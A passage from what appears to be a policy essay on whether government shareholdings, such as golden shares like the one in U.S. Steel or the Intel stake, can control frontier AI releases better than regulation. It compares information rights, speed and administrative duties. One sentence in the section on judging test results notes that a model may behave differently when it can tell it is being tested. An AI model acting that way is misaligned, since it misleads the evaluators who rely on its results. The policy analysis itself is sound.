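Suppose the government also becomes an owner and reviews the 80 releases that the rule let through, of which 8 are dangerous and 72 are safe. Each dangerous release let through counts as 10 units of harm and each safe release blocked counts as 1, including the 8 safe releases the rule already blocked. A careful owner stops 6 of the dangerous releases and mistakenly stops 9 of the safe ones, so total harm falls from 88 to 2 × 10 + 17 × 1 = 37. A political owner approves models from companies it favors and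 blocks models from companies it dislikes. If it stops 2 of the dangerous releases and 36 of the safe ones, total harm rises to 6 × 10 + 44 × 1 = 104.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| Rule alone | 8 | 8 | 88 |
| Careful owner alone | 5 | 10 | 60 |
| Rule and careful owner | 2 | 17 | 37 |
| Rule and political owner | 6 | 44 | 104 |

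The result depends on the owner's judgement and on how much worse a dangerous release is than a mistaken hold. The political owner prevents two dangerous releases but adds 36 mistaken holds, so it would be worth having if a dangerous release did more than 18 times as much harm as a mistaken hold. Someone who thinks the next model could cause a catastrophe should therefore accept an owner with much worse judgement than someone who expects ordinary accidents. But mistaken holds might also do serious harm, because, as Winter and Bullock point out, a powerful model in the right hands could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

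A regulator with a statutory power to impose safety holds would also reach the careful owner's total of 37 if it reviewed the same 80 releases with the same judgement. The example therefore supports giving somebody discretion over unforeseen cases. To show that this should be an owner, supporters need a reason to think that an owner would judge better, or act sooner, than a regulator with the same discretion.

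### What control does to incentives

Grossman and Hart also warn that when one party gains control, the other has less reason to invest, because it can no longer be sure of keeping what it earns.

Suppose a developer could spend $1 billion to train a model that would earn $1.5 billion. If the government could veto the release after the developer had spent the money, an official could demand half the revenue, or a favour worth as much, in return for approval. The developer would keep $750 million, less than the training cost, so it would not start the training run. A licensing agency can create the same problem, but its duty to give reasons makes it harder for its officials to demand a favour.

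*The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), by Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, compares a state-run prison with one owned by a private contractor. In their model, the manager can spend effort on two kinds of change not foreseen in the contract. A cost cut saves c but lowers quality by b, as when a prison hires cheaper guards and violence rises. An improvement raises quality by β.

The contractor can cut costs without approval, so he keeps the savings c and ignores the loss in quality b. To earn anything from an improvement worth β, he has to bargain with the government, and in the model they split the gain equally, so he gets β/2. A manager who works for the state needs approval for both kinds of change and has a weaker bargaining position, because the government can carry out part of his idea without him. If λ is the fraction of the idea's value that depends on him, he gets λβ/2 for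 an improvement and λ(c − b)/2 for a cost cut.

If a cost cut saves 60 but does 80 of damage, the contractor will make it and gain 60, although society loses 20. The state's manager would gain nothing from proposing it, and the government would refuse it anyway. With λ at 0.4, an improvement worth 100 earns the contractor 50 and the state's manager 20. If developing it takes effort worth 30, only the contractor will do so.

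In Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's terms, an AI developer that skips a month of safety tests to beat a rival is cutting costs, and one that invents a better safeguard is making an improvement. A government that took over a developer could expect fewer skipped tests, but also fewer new safeguards. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny favour public ownership where cost cutting can do serious harm that no contract can specify and where innovation matters little. In frontier AI the potential harm is serious but innovation also matters a great deal, so their model doesn't settle whether a government should own developers. A golden share that gave the government a veto only over releases would probably weaken incentives less than a takeover, since the company would keep its profits and its managers.

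Kovvali and Macey, in *Private Profits and Public Business*, argue that the government should help govern some private companies, for example through a say in hiring, firing and executive pay. They have in mind electric utilities, defence contractors, banks and drug makers, where the government may set a firm's profits, guarantee demand for its product or have to rescue it if it fails. Such a firm can take advantage of the government. For example, a defence contractor halfway through a project can demand more money because nobody else could easily finish it. They argue that even a well-funded regulator cannot predict every contingency and write a rule for it.

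Shareholders in these industries already have weak incentives to innovate, so government control sacrifices less innovation. It would sacrifice more at frontier AI developers, which still compete for most of their customers. Kovvali and Macey's argument would apply better to these developers if the US government came to depend on one or two of them for its cyber defence.

Evidence from companies with state owners is hard to interpret. R Street, which opposes government stakes in AI companies, blames Germany's slow broadband on the state's remaining stake in Deutsche Telekom. It says state backing encouraged the company to protect its old copper network instead of taking risks, and it contrasts Germany with Scandinavia. But the Norwegian and Swedish states also held large stakes in their countries' main telephone companies in those years, so state ownership can't be the whole explanation.

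In R Street's account of Airbus, the A380 airliner fell more than two years behind schedule in 2006, and the parent company had to restructure. The French president and the German chancellor then negotiated over which country's workers would lose their jobs. An urgent decision can take longer when governments with different interests all have a say.

### The golden share in U.S. Steel

Golden shares date from Margaret Thatcher's privatizations in 1980s Britain, but the United States had little experience with them until Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025. President Biden had blocked the takeover shortly before he left office. Trump's order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*, prohibited it unless the companies signed a national security agreement in line with a government draft of 13 June. They signed, accepted a golden share as part of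 the bargain, and closed the deal on 18 June.

PublicSource quotes the central clause of the company's new charter. While Trump is President, the company may not take any of the listed steps without "the written consent of Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee". At any other time it needs the written consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments. Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025), a repost of a CNBC report, gives the list:

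- changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or relocating the company abroad;
- closing, idling or selling production sites through 2035, or the Granite City Works in Illinois through 2027;
- cutting employees' base salaries through 2030;
- reducing, waiving or delaying $10.8 billion of promised investment;
- buying a US business that competes with U.S. Steel or its suppliers.

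The share also lets the government appoint one director, but it carries no financial stake.

Because the clause requires consent, the company has to ask first, as it would under a licensing system, and it may not go ahead if nobody answers. In the weekend case, a share with this wording that covered model releases would have stopped Monday's release without any action by the officials.

Trump holds the share himself. A White House official told CNBC that later presidents could also take over the veto personally, although the charter gives it to the two departments. Stephen Heifetz, a lawyer who once served on the committee that reviews foreign takeovers, thought the difference was arguably a matter of appearances, since both departments report to the President.

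The first test came within three months. In early September 2025, U.S. Steel told the 800 or so workers at Granite City that it would stop processing steel there in November but keep paying them. The plant had only processed slabs since idling its last working blast furnace in 2023. Fortune (2025), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found out, he phoned the company's chief executive, David Burritt, and said that he wouldn't allow the plant to stop and that Trump would use the golden share.

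On Friday 19 September the company reversed its decision and said it would keep sending slabs to Granite City indefinitely. The following Monday the White House said it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to the Associated Press's *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025).

About two weeks passed between the company's announcement and its reversal, and the intervention itself may have taken one phone call. No rulemaking could be that fast. However, U.S. Steel had announced the plan about two months before it was due to take effect, so officials had no need to hurry. Getting the share had also been slow, since the takeover negotiations lasted a year and a half, according to The Japan Times (2025). Washington could insist on a golden share because it had the power to block the deal, and it has no such leverage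 over a frontier AI developer that isn't selling itself to a foreign buyer.

Much of what happened at Granite City is still unclear. U.S. Steel said it had "found a solution" but did not describe it, and it declined to discuss the White House's claim. The public doesn't know whether the company asked for written consent or whether Trump formally refused. The Japan Times attributes the *Journal*'s account of the phone call to one unnamed person. According to Fortune, the government had not published the full terms of the national security agreement when the deal closed.

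It was also debatable whether the share covered the decision. Its list includes "idling" a plant, and U.S. Steel planned to stop the work but keep paying the workers. The steelworkers' union accused the company of trying to evade its commitments, and the company replied that it was fully complying with them. U.S. Steel backed down, so no court had to decide who was right.

Later accounts conflict. In CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*, from January 2026, Burritt denied that the President had vetoed the decision on Granite City. He said the company had restarted a blast furnace there because demand had risen, but he accepted that it would need approval to close a plant. In April he said the golden share hadn't altered the company's strategy, according to Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026). When asked in June whether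 the government had used the share, Lutnick answered "A little bit", then indicated that the government had not needed to.

The White House's version fits the timing better, because the company dropped its plan within about two weeks and gave no business reason at the time. But both sides benefit from their own accounts, since the White House wants credit for saving the plant and Burritt needs to appear in charge of the company while staying on good terms with the administration.

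In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, dated 20 November 2025, Trump (2025) named William Kimmitt, a senior Commerce Department official, to exercise the share's powers on his behalf, and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the board. The Granite City decision came earlier, when Trump held the power personally, which helps explain why a call from a cabinet member was enough. Getting written consent from two departments may well take longer.

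### Who argues for public control, and why

Lutnick has come closest to arguing for government shares on the grounds of speed, though he was talking about steel. In CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*, from June 2026, he says that when something comes up, Burritt can talk to him for a minute or to Trump for 30 seconds, and he presents this as a strength of the arrangement.

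Prominent advocates of public control over AI companies give other reasons. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders want the government to nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic if investors lose faith in them. The government would run the companies' research like the national laboratories and their computing like a public utility. Schneier and Sanders argue that the models could then become open and responsive to the public, and that the government could limit training resources according to the costs and benefits for society. This could help with safety, but it would come through congressional oversight, which is rarely quick. The plan also depends on a market collapse that may never come, so it would not help officials who need to stop a release within days.

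Senator Sanders wants Americans to be able to slow AI down, but under his bill that would take a vote of seven commissioners. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects the government to take over the most advanced AI work in about 2027 or 2028, and he compares this to the Manhattan Project. Winter and Bullock describe his motive as national security.

The argument from speed is more familiar in debates about emergency powers, which don't require government ownership. Winter and Bullock say that these powers were for years a central focus of writing on AI governance. In the classic scenarios, such as terrorists using AI to design a biological weapon, the government would have to act fast. Supporters of ownership have appealed to the same urgency, but they still have to show that owning shares is a better response than a statute that permits emergency orders.

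### Flexible regulation as an alternative

Winter and Bullock accept most of the complaint about rules but draw a different conclusion. Under their strategy, which they call radical optionality, the government would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate well. They argue that a measure would be worth paying for even if it had a 95% chance of being a waste of money, given what is at stake. They propose better access to information about models, testing by government experts, and a reserve corps of private-sector specialists whom officials could call in during an emergency.

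One proposed remedy for the slowness of rules is the if-then commitment, a rule that takes effect only when a stated condition occurs. For example, if tests showed that a model could shut down a power grid without human help, a rule could bar its developer from releasing it until the problem was fixed. The agency would hear objections and give its reasons in advance, and the prohibition would apply as soon as the test result arrived. Just before a release, this would be as fast as a golden share, provided that someone had foreseen the danger.

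For unforeseen dangers, they suggest management-based regulation. The law would require each developer to find and reduce the risks of its own models, but leave it a wide choice of methods. This duty could cover the model that persuades bank employees to reveal their passwords. But the developer would be the first to judge the risk, and in the weekend case it has already judged the risk acceptable. Officials who disagreed would still need the power to stop the release.

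Winter and Bullock also want agencies, rather than legislatures, to define which models the law covers, because an agency can update a definition sooner. Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023. Changing an agency rule would be quicker than amending a statute, but it normally requires notice and comment, and the fastest rulemaking that GAO found took about a year. Congress could let the agency skip notice and comment. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that this would take away a chance for the public to be heard, and they would rely instead on narrow powers and on oversight by Congress and the White House.

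Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out wider emergency powers because officials could abuse them. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish an American company for lawful positions it had taken in a contract negotiation. Yet one might want officials to have those same powers in a real emergency. Where possible, Winter and Bullock prefer measures that help a government protect people without making it equally able to threaten them. A veto over model releases would not meet that standard, since an official could use it against a dangerous model or against a company that had refused to sign a contract.

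## Whether an owner is better informed than a regulator

Supporters of government ownership also claim that an owner is better informed than a regulator. They could mean that an owner sees more of what happens inside an AI developer, understands more of what it sees, or learns of a danger sooner. A government could gain any one of these advantages without the others.

### What a shareholder may inspect

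Delaware law lets any shareholder, however small its holding, inspect some company records. The shareholder must make a written demand under oath that describes its purpose and the records it wants with "reasonable particularity", and it may see only records specifically related to that purpose. The available records include minutes of board meetings, materials the board received in connection with its actions, and three years of annual financial statements. The company can require confidentiality and black out unrelated passages.

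Shareholders could once get emails if they showed a need for them. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Holmes, Crough et al., 2025) explains that a March 2025 amendment left informal emails off the list of records shareholders can ordinarily inspect. A shareholder who wants them must now show a "compelling need" and provide clear and convincing evidence that those particular records are necessary.

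In the weekend case, the outside tester's result is probably in an email to the company's safety team. A shareholder would have no ordinary right to see it unless someone had put it before the board for a decision. If managers approve releases themselves, there may be no board papers about the model.

The shareholder's purpose must also relate to its "interest as a stockholder", and protecting the public from cyberattacks may not qualify. In 1971 the Minnesota Supreme Court refused to let Charles Pillsbury inspect Honeywell's records about its weapons for the Vietnam War, because he had bought shares to advance his political views and had shown no concern for his investment.

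A government would do better to allege wrongdoing by the directors, since courts require little proof when a shareholder asks to inspect records. Holmes and colleagues describe a July 2025 case in which Delaware's Supreme Court revived a shareholder's demand to inspect Amazon's records. Lawsuits and investigations alleging anticompetitive conduct were enough to justify the shareholder's suspicion of wrongdoing. In another case, a judge accepted news articles that relied on anonymous sources. But a developer that releases a risky model may have broken no law, and even a successful demand would usually produce only minutes and slides.

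### What a director may learn and pass on

A director can see much more than a shareholder. Manwaring (2016), in *When May a Director Inspect the Company's Books and Records?*, calls the access of a director with a proper purpose "virtually unfettered". If the company objects, it must prove that the director's purpose is improper, whereas a shareholder who wants the minutes must prove that its own purpose is proper. A government's director could therefore ask for the tester's email on the Friday, but she might not be able to show it to the government.

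*The Limits on Sharing Confidential Information with Activists* (Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, 2024) explains the Delaware rule through a dispute at Illumina, a gene-sequencing company. Funds linked to the investor Carl Icahn owned less than 2% of Illumina but persuaded the other shareholders to elect one of their candidates to the board. The new director, who worked for another Icahn company, gave the funds confidential documents, which they used to prepare a lawsuit against current and former Illumina directors.

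In January 2024 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, ruled that an Illumina director had no right to share the company's confidential information with the shareholder that had nominated him. A director may pass such information to the shareholder behind the appointment if the shareholder has a right to choose the director, through its votes or a contract, or if the director controls the shareholder or owes it the duties of a trustee. Nominating a candidate whom others then elect is not enough. Illumina's director had also agreed to a code of conduct that prohibited sharing confidential information.

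A government that owned 5% of an AI developer and merely nominated a board candidate would be in the same position as the Icahn funds. The golden share in U.S. Steel gives the government a stronger position because it includes the right to appoint a director, currently a Commerce Department lawyer. The department could probably see what he sees. A commission with half the votes, as in the Sanders bill, would also have a good claim to see what its directors see if it could elect them by itself.

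The rule is not fully settled. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Information-Sharing Between Activists and Their Director Nominees* (2024) says it is unclear whether the shareholder keeps its access to board information after its right to choose a director ends. The National Law Review quotes a 2013 Delaware decision under which the shareholder is "generally entitled to the same information as the director", but notes that an earlier decision seems to conflict with it. A cautious developer would settle the matter by contract, and might require the government's director to promise confidentiality before she took her seat, because a department could use board papers to bring a case against the company, much as the Icahn funds did.

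A director's right to information also covers only the company's existing records. She can read a report on the model's hacking ability, but if the company never tested how well several copies of it work together, there is no report on that. To get that test run, she would have to persuade the managers or the rest of the board.

Company law gives the holder of a golden share no standard information rights, so the holder has only those written into the share. If the share makes certain decisions subject to the holder's consent, an official can withhold consent until she has seen the test results. This gives the holder some leverage, but only when the company needs consent for one of those decisions.

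### What the Intel stake lets the government see

The US government became one of the largest shareholders in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Intel announced that the government would hold 9.9% as a passive owner, without a board seat "or other governance or information rights".

The terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the company's report to the US securities regulator, fit that description. The government agreed to pay Intel about $8.9 billion, all from existing programmes: about $5.7 billion from a CHIPS Act grant agreement and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme for making chips for national security. In return, Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million shares. It put 158.7 million of these in escrow, to be released as the Secure Enclave money arrives, and the government cannot vote them until then.

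The Commerce Department must vote for the board's candidates and proposals and against any that the board doesn't recommend. It may vote freely only on matters that would:

- breach the share agreement or the attached warrants;
- end or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government;
- seriously impair Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the agreement.

The department also does not have to vote in a way that breaks the law. None of these exceptions is specifically about safety or information. If another shareholder proposed that Intel publish its security tests on new chips and the board opposed the proposal, the department would ordinarily have to vote against it, even if its own officials wanted to read the tests.

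The full agreement, which Intel attached to the filing, has an inspection clause, but it applies when the government sells shares in a registered offering. The government's representatives and the banks handling the sale may then examine financial records, documents and properties, as buyers' advisers customarily do. The government can also ask for Intel's latest annual or quarterly report, but Intel satisfies that request by filing the report publicly. As a registered shareholder, the department has presumably kept the ordinary right to inspect minutes.

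The government may even have lost access to information when it became an owner. Such grant agreements usually require the recipient to report on its progress, because the funder pays in stages. Under the share deal, the department agreed to treat Intel's obligations under the grant agreement as discharged, as far as the law allowed, except those for Secure Enclave. The filing does not list the duties that ended, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

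Officials could have bargained for more access to information, but investors have a financial reason not to. A shareholder with confidential information may have to wait until it becomes public before selling. A government that wants to trade its shares in an AI developer may therefore prefer not to be present when the company discusses a dangerous model.

### What economists expect ownership to reveal

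David Sappington and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *Privatization, Information and Incentives* (1987) that, under strict conditions, a government can do as well with a private producer as with its own by promising to pay whatever the output is worth to the public and then auctioning the right to produce it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small version of a service is worth 100 to the public and a large version 150. The small one costs 40. The large one costs either 60 or 120, with equal probability, and the producer finds out which only after winning the auction. If the cost is 60, the producer earns 150 − 60 = 90 from the large version and 100 − 40 = 60 from the small one, so it builds the large one. If the cost is 120, the large version earns only 30, so the producer builds the small one and earns 60. An official who knew the cost would have made the same choices. The expected profit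 is (90 + 60) / 2 = 75, and competing bidders will offer up to 75 for the right to produce. The government receives the whole expected gain, although it never learns the cost.

For the auction to work, the bidders must be equally well informed and indifferent to risk, the government must be able to put a value on the output, and the winner must be able to bear any loss. Frontier AI does not meet the last two conditions. The government cannot set a price in advance for a kind of cyberattack that nobody has imagined, and a dangerous release could do more damage than the developer could pay for. Officials therefore need to know some of what the company knows.

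*Economic Rationales for the Scope of Privatization* (Shapiro and Willig, 1990) compares an official who runs a public enterprise with one who regulates a private firm. The economist Jean-Jacques Laffont quotes its central claim: "The form of ownership matters only if there is some private noncontractible information." This is information that one side has but the parties cannot write into a contract, often because no court could verify it.

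In one theory of government ownership, the official who runs an enterprise sees its costs and profits, while a regulator has to give a private firm a reason to reveal them. Suppose a month's delay would cost an AI developer $10 million, but the developer claims it would cost $100 million. A regulator who offers compensation without knowing the true figure must pay $100 million to be sure the company will agree. An official running the company would see the accounts and know that the delay would cost $10 million.

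The same knowledge makes it easier for an official to misuse the company, for example to reward a region that votes for the President. Private ownership makes that harder because the official knows less about the company. Shapiro and Willig's argument therefore supports public ownership when officials' aims are close to the public's, and private ownership when they are not.

The theory also assumes that an official runs the enterprise. An investor with a 5% stake and no board seat learns the company's costs when the other shareholders do. Even full ownership may reveal less than the theory assumes. Grossman and Hart, whose work on incomplete contracts underlies the argument for flexibility, held that an owner can audit a subsidiary no better than a customer can audit a separate company that has agreed to it. Laffont is also cautious, because any weakness in how a government manages a public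 firm can reappear in how it regulates a private one.

Ownership can also give a government a reason not to find out whether a company's products are dangerous. Strada's *The Shareholder President* describes a hypothetical case in which the government owns a large stake in a chemical company and a whistleblower accuses the company of hiding evidence that its cleaning product causes cancer. The securities regulator opens an investigation. The President, who has boasted about the investment and faces re-election, orders the regulator's chairman to close it. A government that owned shares in an AI company would face the same temptation when an investigation threatened the share price.

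### Who could judge a test result

A finance official can read a balance sheet, but model evaluation results are harder to interpret. Suppose a report shows that a model completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks. The official needs to know whether the testers gave the model good tools and enough attempts, whether the company switched off the model's safeguards for the test, and whether the model behaved differently because it could tell it was being tested. An official who can't answer these questions may find 12 out of 40 reassuring when a better test would have produced 30.

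Few people in a ministry or an investment fund could answer them. Observer counts 49 federal equity and quasi-equity deals worth $30.8 billion since January 2025, and argues that the money is arriving faster than the expertise to oversee it. The article also raises concerns about what happens when the outside experts who negotiated the deals leave government. It proposes that each company have a security officer who answers to a board committee and can stop a shipment. That officer would be an employee, so the government would learn only what the company had to disclose.

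Regulators have the same weakness. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) refer to the US government's "dearth of technical expertise" in this area, but they see learning as perhaps the main task of AI regulation for now. They would regulate large developers as companies, identified for instance by their yearly spending on AI research, instead of regulating models above a certain size. Officials could then ask about risks that testing any single model would not reveal, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system.

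The US government does have some specialists. The Commerce Department, which holds the Intel shares, also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. The center's staff could advise the department on how to use a stake in an AI developer, but they could examine the same test results for a regulator.

### Access without shares

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 and staffed with technical specialists, owns no shares in the companies whose models it tests. It and its US counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, and later OpenAI's o1. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had also given the institute unfinished versions of its safeguards and versions of a product with some protections removed. The testers sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. A shareholder has no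 right to this access, and a director would get it only if the company agreed to provide it.

The institute's weakness is that its access depends on the companies' consent. In 2025 Google told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its public release, too late for officials to seek a delay. Companies can also control what testers publish. OpenAI showed METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, some of GPT-5's reasoning and answered its questions about the model, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report.

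In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company. These evaluators could notice a danger while a model is still in training, which is when Ball and Ramakrishnan say dangerous properties are most likely to arise. Their usefulness will depend on whether they can run their own tests on unreleased models, read internal discussions, and alert the government without the company's permission. They would also need protection against the company ending the arrangement after an unwelcome finding.

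A statute can provide that protection. At American nuclear power plants, the regulator's resident inspectors have a legal right to the same access as regular employees. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models, including their source code, and fine a developer that refuses. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers to report certain serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A golden share limited to releases would not cover internal use.

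Ownership gives no comparable guarantee of early warning. If a company doesn't answer a demand for records, the shareholder has to wait five business days before asking a court for them. Directors can also learn of events late. Helen Toner, a former director of OpenAI, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The board controlled the company and had every right to ask, but didn't know there was anything to ask about. At Granite City, Lutnick apparently learned of U.S. Steel's plan only after the company had told its workers, even though the government already held the golden share.

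The useful information in these cases came from rights of access, which a contract or statute can grant to a government that owns no shares. A director can still ask about subjects that legislators did not think to list in a narrow reporting law, and a company cannot withdraw a board seat as easily as a voluntary testing agreement. Congress could match both advantages by giving inspectors a general right to examine records and test models, and that right would also cover developers that refused to sell the government shares.

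## How ownership acts avoid administrative duties

If an inspector or a director learns that a model is dangerous, an official still has to stop it. Critics of ownership-based safety control mainly object that an official who stops it as a shareholder owes almost none of the four administrative duties.

A safety hold keeps a company from doing something it would otherwise be free to do, for the sake of people outside the company. The effect is the same whether an official signs an order or refuses consent under a golden share. Critics infer that both are exercises of public power and should carry the four duties whatever their legal form. American law attaches few of those duties to a shareholder's acts, so on this view safety control by ownership would lack procedural legitimacy even if every hold were correct.

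In *We the Shareholders*, UCLA law professor Michaels argues that a government acting through the market can sometimes operate in "the procedural equivalent of a duty-free zone". He makes exceptions for ordinary government purchasing and the Postal Service, which have detailed rules, but no such rules cover the government's shares.

### What the law requires of a government shareholder

The APA's duties apply to agency action, which includes rules, orders, licences and sanctions. A rule is an agency statement with future effect that implements or sets law or policy, and it may concern a single company. A licence includes any "approval" or "other form of permission", so a company could argue that an official who refuses consent under a golden share has denied it a licence. The government would reply that the power comes from the company's charter, not from a statute. No court seems to have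 settled the point. A shareholder vote fits these definitions less well because it only counts towards the company's own decision.

Suppose the Commerce Department held shares in four AI developers and decided to vote against any director who approved a release without outside testing. That policy would work much like a rule for the four companies. But the APA, in 5 U.S.C. 553(a)(2), exempts matters relating to "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts" from notice-and-comment rulemaking. The shares are public property, and the department would have acquired them by contract, so it could adopt the policy immediately without publishing it. A researcher who knew that the tests missed attacks by many copies of a model would have no comment period in which to say so.

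In 1969 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended abolishing the exemption. The federal health department gave it up voluntarily in 1971 and took it back in 2025, so an agency's promise to follow extra procedure may not outlast a change of policy.

A hold on a single model is closer to an order than to a rule, and the APA requires much less for orders. An agency that denies a company's written request must normally notify the company promptly and briefly explain why. Constitutional due process usually entitles the company to a hearing too, though in an emergency the hearing can come after the hold takes effect. Officials who use a golden share instead of an emergency order therefore avoid a brief explanation and a later hearing.

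The duty to give reasons is the easiest to avoid. Where a company's charter requires the government's written consent for certain decisions, as U.S. Steel's does, officials can block one by not replying, so there may be no record of their reasons.

Judicial review is harder to avoid completely, but a company challenging a veto in court faces several obstacles. One is *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). Massachusetts sued after losing a House seat because of how the government counted federal employees serving abroad. The Supreme Court held that the President is not an agency under the APA, so nobody can use the act to challenge his decisions as arbitrary. It also held that the Commerce Secretary's report of the census figures was not a final decision, because the President could still change them.

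If Trump did use his personal veto over U.S. Steel to save the Granite City plant, as the White House says, nobody could have challenged that decision under the APA. A Commerce Department official now exercises the veto for him. The company could argue that the APA covers these decisions because the official acts for an agency, and the government could answer that the official uses only the President's power. Lower courts have disagreed about similar delegations.

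Even when the shareholder is clearly an agency, the APA bars review of decisions that Congress has left so completely to officials' discretion that a judge has no standard to apply. A statute that said only that the Secretary may buy and vote shares could exempt those decisions from APA review.

Sovereign immunity, the principle that nobody can sue the government without its consent, is a separate obstacle for the other shareholders. In Delaware, minority shareholders can sue a private controlling shareholder for damages if it enriches itself at their expense. Strada, relying on Kahan and Rock's *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder* (2011), notes that immunity combined with state law makes such conduct hard to police when the government is in control. The APA waives immunity only for suits that seek something other than money.

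Government ownership may also leave nobody willing to sue. A regulated company can lobby against a rule or take the agency to court, but Michaels points out that once the government controls the board, company law makes the managers the government's agents, and they have to follow its directives.

The Constitution can still bind a government-owned corporation that is exempt from administrative duties. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), an artist sued because Amtrak, the passenger railway, had rejected his political advertisement for a billboard in a New York station. The Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government for free speech purposes, although the statute creating it declared that it was not. The ruling covers corporations that the government creates by special law for public purposes, with a permanent right to appoint most of the directors.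 But the Court accepted that Congress's declaration could free Amtrak from statutes such as the APA.

OpenAI and Anthropic would fall outside *Lebron* even if the government bought most of their shares, because private founders created them. The Constitution would probably not bind the companies, but it would bind the official who cast the government's vote or refused its consent. That official could not lawfully use a veto to punish a chief executive for criticizing the President. But the company would have to prove the motive, and the official would not have had to give a reason for the veto.

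A larger government stake can bring more administrative duties. *Reinventing the Government Corporation* (Froomkin, 1995) reports that most wholly owned federal corporations are subject to large parts of the APA, while those with private shareholders may escape even the constitutional limits on government. A national AI laboratory chartered by Congress and wholly owned by the government might therefore have more procedural duties to the public than a private developer in which the President held a golden share.

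### The rescues of 2008 and 2009

During the financial crisis, the government took large stakes in companies it also regulated. Davidoff (2011), in *Uncomfortable Embrace*, calls this method "regulation by deal" because officials negotiated different terms with each company as it neared failure. The table combines his account with Strada's figures. The General Motors (GM) figure is the government's holding after the 2009 bankruptcy.

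| Company | Federal stake | Formal control |
|---|---|---|
| AIG (insurance) | 79.9%, later 77.9% | Majority, with trustees casting the votes |
| GM | About 61% | Majority |
| GMAC (car loans) | 56% | Majority |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (mortgages) | 79.9% | Complete, because a federal regulator ran both companies |
| Citigroup | 34% of the voting shares | Minority |
| Chrysler | 8% | Minority |
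| Bank of America | $20 billion of preferred shares | No vote |
| 707 banks and other institutions | $200 billion of preferred shares and warrants | No ordinary vote |

The government kept its stake in AIG just under 80% so that the company's debts would not appear on the federal balance sheet. The Obama administration said it held shares in companies only because of the emergency, would leave them alone, and would sell as soon as practicable.

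Accounts differ on how far officials kept to this. Michaels writes that the government used its controlling shares to impose reforms of governance, labour relations and environmental conduct on companies such as GM and AIG, in a process he calls "largely swift and dictatorial". In his account, officials hardly had to worry about judges or public comment, and gave public notice mainly of what they were proud of. Davidoff thinks the Treasury gave up too much control. He would have kept at least the power to replace a majority of the directors, in case gentler influence failed.

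The disagreement is partly about what counts as control. The trustees who voted the AIG shares had almost no instructions beyond seeing that AIG repaid the government and not disrupting the markets. Yet officials repeatedly had AIG's directors and top managers replaced, and the Treasury Secretary phoned one chief executive to tell him to step aside. According to Davidoff, outsiders still didn't know whether AIG had ever refused a government request. The public could hardly hold officials to their promise to leave the company alone without knowing what they had asked of it.

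In *The Bailout Through a Public Choice Lens*, Verret (2010) argues that administrative law offers little remedy for political interference in companies the government holds a stake in. This is partly because Congress wrote exceptions into the bailout law, but mainly because the government's power is often implicit. When managers do what they expect the Treasury to want, there is no order for a judge to review.

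Verret's best example is Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, which proposed to sell $3 billion of tax credits to Goldman Sachs and Berkshire Hathaway. Fannie Mae had no profits to use the credits against, and they were losing value on its books. The Treasury blocked the sale because the buyers would have used the credits to pay less tax. A private owner would have wanted the money. Verret opposes this kind of government control and draws mostly on press reports of conflicts, so his cases show how interference can happen but not how common it was.

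Congress authorized most of the rescue in the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of October 2008, which Strada says effectively blocked court review. A court could still find a Treasury decision arbitrary, but for the act's main powers it could issue an injunction only if the Treasury had violated the Constitution. A bank that proved its case might therefore have won little more than a finding in its favour.

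In place of judges the act relied on reporting and oversight:

- A Financial Stability Oversight Board reviewed how the Treasury used its powers, though the Treasury Secretary was one of its members.
- A Congressional Oversight Panel reported to Congress every 30 days.
- The Government Accountability Office monitored the programme.
- A special inspector general audited it and investigated abuses.

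The act also released the money in stages, so that Congress could object before the Treasury spent it all, and required the Treasury to publish each purchase within two business days. These measures provided considerable notice and some reasons, but mainly for how the Treasury spent public money. None of these bodies could cancel an instruction to a company or give the people affected a hearing.

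The Federal Reserve made its first loan to AIG, and bargained for the stake that came with it, in September 2008, before Congress had passed the act. Two administrations used the act to rescue carmakers, although Congress had written it to help financial institutions.

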